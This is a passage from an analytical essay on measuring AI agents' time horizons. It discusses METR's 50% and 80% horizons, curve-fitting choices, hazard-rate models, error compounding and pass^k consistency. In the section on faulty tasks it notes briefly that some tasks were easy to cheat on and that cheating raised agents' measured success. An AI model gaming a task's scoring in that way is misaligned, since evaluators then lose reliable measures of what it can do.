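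The corrected curve still depends heavily on very easy tasks, because the fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% is ten times the penalty for one with a predicted probability of 50%. To see how much this mattered, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

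METR then tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by capping predicted success at 99.5%. Others reduced the influence of individual surprising results or assumed no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

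To compare the alternatives, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted them best. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each agent, though it doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope. With a common slope, the horizon ratio is the same for every agent. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a ratio of about five with the common slope, compared with about ten when Opus 4.6 has its own slope.

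The recorded human times for tasks are another source of error. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, so passing those tasks inflates a strong agent's 50% horizon. Some tasks with short recorded times actually take longer, and failures on those lower the 80% horizon.

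METR tried two corrections for these errors. Capping every human time at eight hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The second correction, SIMEX, adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons without error. For Opus 4.6, it reduced the 50% horizon by 36% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from 0 to 60%.

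METR also checked whether the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public affected the results. Without those tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Most of that drop came from a few of the RE-Bench research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems, so a handful of them added almost five hours to its horizon.

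| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for every agent | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| SIMEX correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

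Some of the "about" figures are calculated from percentages METR gives. Every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, and most raise the 80% horizon. The horizon ratio falls in every row, to between about 4.5 and 8.5. The true gap between the two horizons is therefore probably smaller than in METR's published pairs, at least for this model.

### Faulty tasks

A task that no agent can pass, because its instructions are wrong or its scoring program rejects correct answers, keeps measured success below 100%. If 2% of tasks at every length were faulty, an agent would have to pass 81.6% of the sound tasks to reach a measured 80%. With the slope of 0.58 that METR's first figures imply for Opus 4.5, the measured 80% horizon would be about 17% too short. The 50% horizon would be 7% too short, and the 95% horizon 59% too short.

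These figures assume that each horizon comes directly from the true success curve. Fitting a logistic curve instead could make the problem worse, because failures on faulty short tasks would also flatten the fitted curve.

Nobody has published what share of the tasks still in the suite are faulty, but METR found many faulty tasks in the original suite. For version 1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and redefined 40 others, almost a third in total. Some of these were easy to cheat on rather than impossible. Cheating raises measured success, which partly hides the effect of the impossible tasks.

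### A nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They used the same spline for all the models, which requires estimating far fewer quantities than fitting a separate spline for each model.

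Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions. One adds the spline to a logistic curve with a common slope. The other is an item-response model that allows for similarities within task families and treats repeated attempts at a task as related. They tested both on task families left out of the fitting, using 12 measures of accuracy, some of which scored the 80% horizons directly. On all 12, both versions predicted better on average than the common-slope logistic curve that had done best in METR's comparison.

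In both versions, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A 15-minute task is only slightly harder for models than a four-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons within that stretch are hard to estimate precisely. If an agent passes close to 80% of tasks throughout it, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. But the three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The spline changed the estimates most for six weaker models with 50% horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

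The task set that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 should help with the shortage of long tasks, but longer tasks could bring new irregularities. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than those they studied.

### Typical tasks and average success

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that "80% success" is ambiguous because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and that the two ways of defining it give 80% horizons that differ roughly tenfold.

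Moss fitted an item-response model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor was about 23.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing an hour-long task of typical difficulty, and its odds of failure double when a task is as hard as a typical one twice as long. Its chance drops to 46% on an hour-long task as hard as a typical one 4.7 times longer, and rises to 95% on an hour-long task as easy as a typical one 4.7 times shorter. Its average success rate across all three tasks is 74%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. To average 80%, it would need shorter tasks. At 50%, the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same horizon.

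Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for average success, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons applied to typical tasks and overstated average performance by about a factor of ten.

Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to attempts at all the tasks, so its 80% horizon is closer to the average. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure described a typical task, but did not withdraw the much shorter estimate. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar statistical model and also calculated average success, but his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter horizons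 and thought that modeling the human times properly would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model gives some independent support to METR's figures. It also averages over easy and hard tasks, but it lets the variation in difficulty depend on task length. For the strongest models, its curve stays close to the common-slope logistic curve, which gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. If Moss's much shorter horizons were right for these models, the two curves should be far apart. I think Moss is right about the distinction but probably wrong about the size of METR's error.

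Average success is the better guide for someone who knows only how long a job takes a human. The typical-task curve suits someone who already knows that the job is of ordinary difficulty for agents, or who wants to compare models without the spread in difficulty flattening their curves. Someone who used it to plan a batch of work of mixed difficulty would see more failures than expected.

### Measuring high reliability directly

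A test on many tasks of the relevant length would avoid the need for a curve. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent runs in a row is p^n. To support a claim of "at least 80%" with 95% confidence, there must be no more than a 5% chance that an agent at exactly 80% would do as well. With no failures, this means 0.8^n ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least 14. A single failure raises the number of runs required by more than half:

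| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 299 matches METR's estimate of around 300 tasks in each band of task length. Passing all 31 tasks in version 1.1 that are eight hours or longer would support a claim of about 91% reliability at that length. Even passing all 228 tasks, many of which take only seconds, would not quite support a claim of 99%.

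The runs also have to be independent. Repeated attempts at one task are not, because an agent that passes a task once usually passes it again. Fourteen attempts at one task can show that an agent is reliable on that task, but testing its reliability on two-hour tasks in general requires 14 different ones drawn at random. An agent that is good enough can easily fail this test, since even one with a true success rate of 95% has only a 49% chance of passing 14 in a row.

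### Which comparisons between models hold up

Comparisons between agents are more accurate than their separate intervals suggest, because the agents attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers all their horizons together. When one agent's horizon is many times another's, the difference is reliable. On version 1.1, the interval is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. No change of method that METR tried comes close to eliminating that gap.

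The general order of the models is also reliable. Nguyen and Fithian's own measure of each model's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's 50% horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). METR's figures are therefore a good index of ability, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful. But METR warns against reading anything into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

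GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are harder to rank. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's on the original suite, but only one and a half times as long on version 1.1, where the intervals overlap widely. Their 80% horizons of 25 and 27 minutes are too close to rank. GPT-5 appears better on tasks under 21 minutes only when each model's curve has its own slope. With a common slope, the curves can't cross, so Opus 4.5 is ahead at every length because its 50% horizon is longer.

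For the same reason, a change in the horizon ratio from one model to the next is weak evidence that agents have become either more or less erratic. The increase in the 80% horizon, from about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is more likely to be real. Many errors in the curve would affect both models in the same direction, so they are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, though they could easily change its size.

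## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks have more steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To complete 80% of such tasks, it would have to get about 97.8% of its steps right.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved this for the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate of *s*:

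n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row and an 80% chance of completing 22. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes both step counts about ten times larger. Sinha and colleagues argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can therefore hide fast growth in the length of tasks agents can complete.

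The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that they all have the same error rate, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent with 90% accuracy per step made all its errors in the same tenth of its runs, it would complete ten-step tasks 90% of the time, because the other runs would contain no errors. If its errors were independent but it noticed and repaired half of them, it would complete 60% of ten-step tasks rather than 35%.

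*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors at different steps. That explanation is probably wrong as it stands, because if the average error rate at each step stays the same, correlation generally concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. For success to fall faster than with independent errors, the error rate has to be higher in longer tasks, or later in them.

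### A constant hazard rate

Nobody has counted the steps in METR's tasks, but human time can stand in for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given no failure so far. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. With *t* for the human time of a task and *h* for the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is

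S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An hour's work carries the same risk whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute pieces that all have to succeed, because the total time determines the risk.

In the model, every other horizon can be calculated from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by ten. METR's original paper found that 50% horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that rate, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it.

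Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, though he didn't run a formal comparison. The similar fit counted in his curve's favour because it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. METR's published 50% and 80% horizons fit his curve less well. A constant hazard implies that every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but in METR's figures the ratio ranges from about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to nearly 14 for Claude Opus 4.6.

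### A falling hazard rate

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds a shape parameter *k* to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. When *k* is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the human time doubles.

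Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these estimates, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). On this view, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. An agent with a given 50% horizon would therefore succeed less often on tasks shorter than that horizon than the constant-hazard model predicts, and more often on longer ones.

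Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k* because its 80% horizon was so much shorter than its 50% horizon, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for the other models. Ord could not explain this and suspected noise in the data. That is plausible, because a few failures on easy tasks strongly affected METR's own curve for that model.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours. The table compares the constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve, and METR's curve, whose full name is log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of time:

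| Prediction | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 30% |

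The three curves match exactly at 50% success, but the longest predicted time horizon is about three times the shortest at 80% and about 30 times the shortest at 99%. The curves also differ for long tasks, where the constant-hazard curve predicts the lowest success rate.

The last two columns both use 0.6 only to make the comparison simple. When Hamilton fitted both curves to the same results, the order at 99% reversed, and the Weibull horizon was one-twentieth of the log-logistic one. This happened because the best-fitting slope β is usually larger than the best-fitting shape *k*. With a slope of 1, for example, the log-logistic 99% horizon is nearly two and a half minutes, about 12 times the Weibull figure in the table. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. The comparison supports his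 conclusion that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

All of these curves come from many tasks, each with a single length. METR records whether an attempt passed, but not when it went wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data cannot show whether the hazard declines over the course of a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

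Suppose, for example, that at every length half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. On four-hour tasks the agent passes 6% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. On eight-hour tasks it passes almost none of the hard ones and 71% of the easy ones, or 36% overall. Predicted success therefore drops from 100% to 45% over the first four hours, but only by a fifth, from 45% to 36%, over the next four. The hazard seems to fall steeply, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, where the hazard was low from the start.

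Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from tasks that each have a Weibull hazard with any shape *k* of at least β, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A slope of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (*k* = 0.6), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce exactly the same curve. Hamilton's Weibull fits have the same problem, because a fitted shape of 0.6 sets only a lower limit on the shape within each task.

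A log-logistic slope above 1 would be more informative, because it implies that the hazard rises within a task, at least early on. It also means the 50% horizon is less than four times the 80% horizon, and METR's published pairs from o3 onwards all have larger ratios. Zhao's fits gave o3 and GPT-5 slopes slightly above 1 on the original suite but below 1 on version 1.1, so whether the slope is above 1 can depend on which tasks are selected.

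How the hazard changes during a task affects whether splitting a long job into pieces helps. If the hazard falls, restarting an agent on every small piece repeats the risky early phase. If it rises, splitting the job should help. If it is constant, splitting makes no difference unless somebody checks the pieces.

### What repeated runs suggest

Zhao gets around the problem by using the repeated attempts that METR's agents make at each task. Suppose an agent attempts the same one-hour task twice. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both attempts succeed equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the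 matching task is longer than two hours.

This relation holds for each task separately, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Zhao could therefore measure, for each AI model, how far apart the curves for single and double successes were along the time axis. In his model, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original, where *k* now describes the hazard within a task.

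For GPT-5 on METR's original suite, succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a 74-minute task (95% interval: 65 to 87 minutes). Under a constant hazard, the equivalent single task would be two hours long, so the much shorter length points to a rising hazard. The intervals for the other four strongest models on that suite were also entirely below two hours. These figures use only pairs of runs that METR started at different times, because runs launched together might fail for a shared reason.

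The evidence from version 1.1 is weaker. Only five of the ten strongest models had enough pairs of runs from different times, and three of the five intervals lay entirely below two hours. For Opus 4.6, the matching task was about 89 minutes long, but its interval just included two hours. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten intervals ruled out a constant hazard. No model's interval in either suite lay entirely above two hours, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard.

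The method needs several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- Repeated runs must be independent once the task is fixed. A shared fault would make runs agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao's check for this would usually miss a moderate correlation.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's decisions about which tasks to run more often must not disturb it.
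- The curve for single successes must be close to log-logistic.
- A one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. This is what allows a comparison between different tasks to say anything about risk during a single task.

The last assumption is the least convincing, because a two-hour debugging problem may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour problem. Without it, Zhao's result means only that the chance of failure rises more than proportionally with human time. The estimates also depend on how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task, and that consistency may arise only because human time is a loose measure of how hard agents find a task. Zhao's negative result is therefore stronger than his positive one. METR's data give no good reason to believe that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but they don't establish that it rises.

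### Adding steps to a simple task

Experiments can separate the effects of length and difficulty by making the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

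The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they lost accuracy over time when they had to keep a running total.

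Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong.

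Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

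Those 2,176 steps don't imply a long time horizon on real work, because each addition takes a person only a few seconds and the model never has to decide what to do next. A wrong total also counts as a permanent failure, so the model has no chance to notice and repair a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read published notes on failed agent runs from three more realistic benchmarks and found signs resembling self-conditioning in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures. They didn't run a controlled test to confirm this.

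### Agents that have to find their own way

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks of varying length, in 10,664 runs. Three tasks gave the agent a sequence of instructions, such as changes to account balances or edits to a text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each point to find the next one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance.

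The results for the larger open models and the three commercial ones on the hidden chain were:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

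Mittal concludes that success follows the p^n formula, which fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the table shows a steeper decline for some models. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B should have gone from 87% at eight steps to about 75% at 16, and Llama 3.3 70B from 67% to about 45%. Their actual rates at 16 steps were 13% and zero. The percentages are all consistent with only 15 runs per cell, but chance alone is unlikely to explain drops this large.

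Accuracy on individual steps fell too, from 58% in the first third of the long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but the hazard rate measures only the risk of a first mistake. An agent that has lost its place will get later steps wrong as a result, which lowers average accuracy even if the risk of a first mistake stays the same.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the model had to read. Shortening the history that the model could see made success fall faster with length, but Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing their models only the most recent turns. The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflicting results. In a running sum, the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so the older text can only mislead it, but cutting the history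 removes necessary information when a task depends on earlier details.

The models in Mittal's study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current agents from the lengths at which they failed. Some of the reported conclusions also don't match the data. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were near-perfect at two steps, but the full results show seven. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average accuracy of 61% per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The measured results are more trustworthy than the projections for longer tasks.

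Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard more directly by counting only the first error of each kind in each run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a list of 400 records one at a time, keeping a count, adding two numbers and flagging any code that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for the additions stayed roughly level. The hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

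The model was no worse in the second half than in the first at catching repeats from five or 40 records earlier. But it missed many repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could occur only late in the list, and it began to flag new codes as old ones as the list of codes grew. This is one small model on an artificial task, but it shows that a single hazard rate can combine skills that deteriorate with skills that do not. The hazard can also rise because later steps are harder.

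### Mistakes in realistic runs

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of more than 3,100 agent runs, found that the mix of failures also changed as tasks got longer. The main bottlenecks were poor planning of subtasks and forgotten information or constraints. An early planning error affected many later actions, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently.

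*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, using models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so the assumption that any error is fatal is too strict. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed it.

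A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Part of that difference may come from pooling easy and hard runs, because a hard task produces many wrong steps even if none of them causes another. But many later errors were consequences of earlier ones. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but reasoning and planning errors more often led to other errors.

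The first fault often comes early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the system had seen evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Early faults are consistent with either a falling or a constant hazard. If an agent has only about a 2% chance of completing a task, a constant hazard would put the median first fault in failed runs at roughly the point Wang and colleagues observed. They studied only failed runs, so their data cannot distinguish a risky start from tasks that were too hard throughout.

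Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the kind of work. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway because of error messages and other feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck without such feedback. Two tasks that take a person equally long, with the same error rate per step, can therefore have very different success rates if only one gives the agent useful feedback after a mistake.

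## Does an agent fail on some tasks or on some attempts?

Suppose a consistent agent solves half of its tasks every time and never solves the others, while an inconsistent agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 50% when it is averaged over tasks and attempts, as METR's is. If each agent attempts every task twice, the consistent agent succeeds both times on 50% of tasks, but the inconsistent one does so on only 25%.

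A user can try the consistent agent once on each kind of job, then assign it only the kinds it passed and expect it to keep passing them. The inconsistent agent does no better than 50% on any kind of job, and one success is no reason to expect another on the same job. Its one advantage is that another attempt may succeed where the last one failed, but this helps only if somebody can tell a good result from a bad one.

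Sorting work by type also requires the user to recognise the types. If the tasks the consistent agent can solve have nothing visible in common, each new task still has a 50% chance of success as far as the user can tell, even though the agent would always succeed or always fail at it. Consistency doesn't help with a batch of unrelated tasks either. Both agents have a 25% chance of completing two different tasks picked at random.

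### Counting repeated successes

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the two agents they are:

| Result | Consistent agent | Inconsistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Both of two attempts succeed (pass^2) | 50% | 25% |
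| All of four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 50% | 6% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) | 50% | 94% |

An inconsistent agent can score high on pass@4, which requires only one of four attempts to succeed, and low on pass^4, which requires all four to succeed. *StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, runs every scenario three times but leaves out pass@3 because it would measure how well an agent does when allowed to retry.

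The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 customer service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change database records, for instance to cancel a booking or issue a refund. Consistency matters in this work because two customers with the same request should get the same answer. *Beyond pass@1* reports that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%.

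That drop, which people usually cite as a sign of unreliability, also shows that GPT-4o was far from the fully inconsistent case. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Many mixtures of tasks would give both published numbers. For example, an agent would match them if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others 48% of the time.

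The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an agent solves a particular task with probability *p*, two attempts both succeed with probability p². Averaged over tasks,

pass^2 = (average success rate)² + variance of the success rate across tasks

The variance is zero for the inconsistent agent and 0.25 for the consistent one, the maximum for an average of 50%. The difference between pass^2 and the square of the average therefore measures how much an agent's success rate varies from task to task.

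Estimating pass^k takes at least *k* attempts per task. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If an agent passes four of six attempts, six of the 15 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 40%. Squaring its 67% success rate would give 44%. This method overestimates pass^2 on average because it also pairs each attempt with itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the estimate assumes the attempts are interchangeable, so an attempt must not change files or records in ways that affect later ones.

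### Repeated attempts in METR's data

METR's agents attempt most tasks several times, so its data show where real agents fall between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the agent passed every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the agent and the task's length.

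The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far shorter or longer than an agent's horizon, and on those almost any agent gets the same result every time. The share of mixed sets shows the difference better, at 17% instead of the expected 40%. The difference is clearest on tasks close to the 50% horizon, where GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two-thirds of tasks. Six independent attempts with even odds would all agree only about 3% of the time.

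Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks at its horizon, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its success rate is 50%, its pass^4 is about 35%, and its pass@4 is about 65%. These pass^4 and pass@4 figures are much closer to the consistent agent's than to the inconsistent agent's.

Most of this consistency probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks that take people equally long. Some may come from faults shared by runs launched together, which Zhao tried to exclude. A fault in METR's servers isn't evidence about the agent, but a model that produces nearly the same output every time would also be consistent when people use it for their own work.

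Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed repeatedly. On METR's original suite, the task length, in human time, at which an agent had a 50% chance of passing all four attempts was 2.33 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, according to Zhao. On version 1.1, it was 2.39 times shorter. Both figures are geometric means over models, so individual agents may differ.

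If an agent always passed or always failed a given task, it would pass four attempts in a row as often as it passed one, so requiring four passes would not shorten its 50% horizon. If it instead had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, it would need a success rate of 84% on each attempt to pass four in a row half the time, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5. If its 50% horizon were five times its 80% horizon, as for most models until late 2025, tasks would have to be about seven times shorter than its 50% horizon for it to reach that rate.

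Merlet Echavarría's ratios imply that an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts at a task a little over two hours long. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, the task could be only about 43 minutes long. The 43-minute figure still applies to someone who needs the agent to succeed at four different tasks, because passing one task doesn't guarantee passing another.

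### Can users tell which tasks will fail?

If agents mostly fail on particular tasks, the subject of the work may help predict which ones. *Beyond pass@1* tested this on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four bands of estimated human time: up to five minutes, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and two hours or more. Each combination of subject and length has 33 tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times in each of two agent set-ups, producing 23,392 completed runs.

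In the simpler set-up, the models' average success rate fell from 76% in the shortest band to 60%, 51% and 52% in the three longer ones. The decline varied widely by subject. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from the agent, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25.

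The differences within a single model are more useful for assigning work. These are success rates on tasks of more than 30 minutes:

| Model | Software engineering | Web research | Document processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77% | 50% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 68% | 54% |

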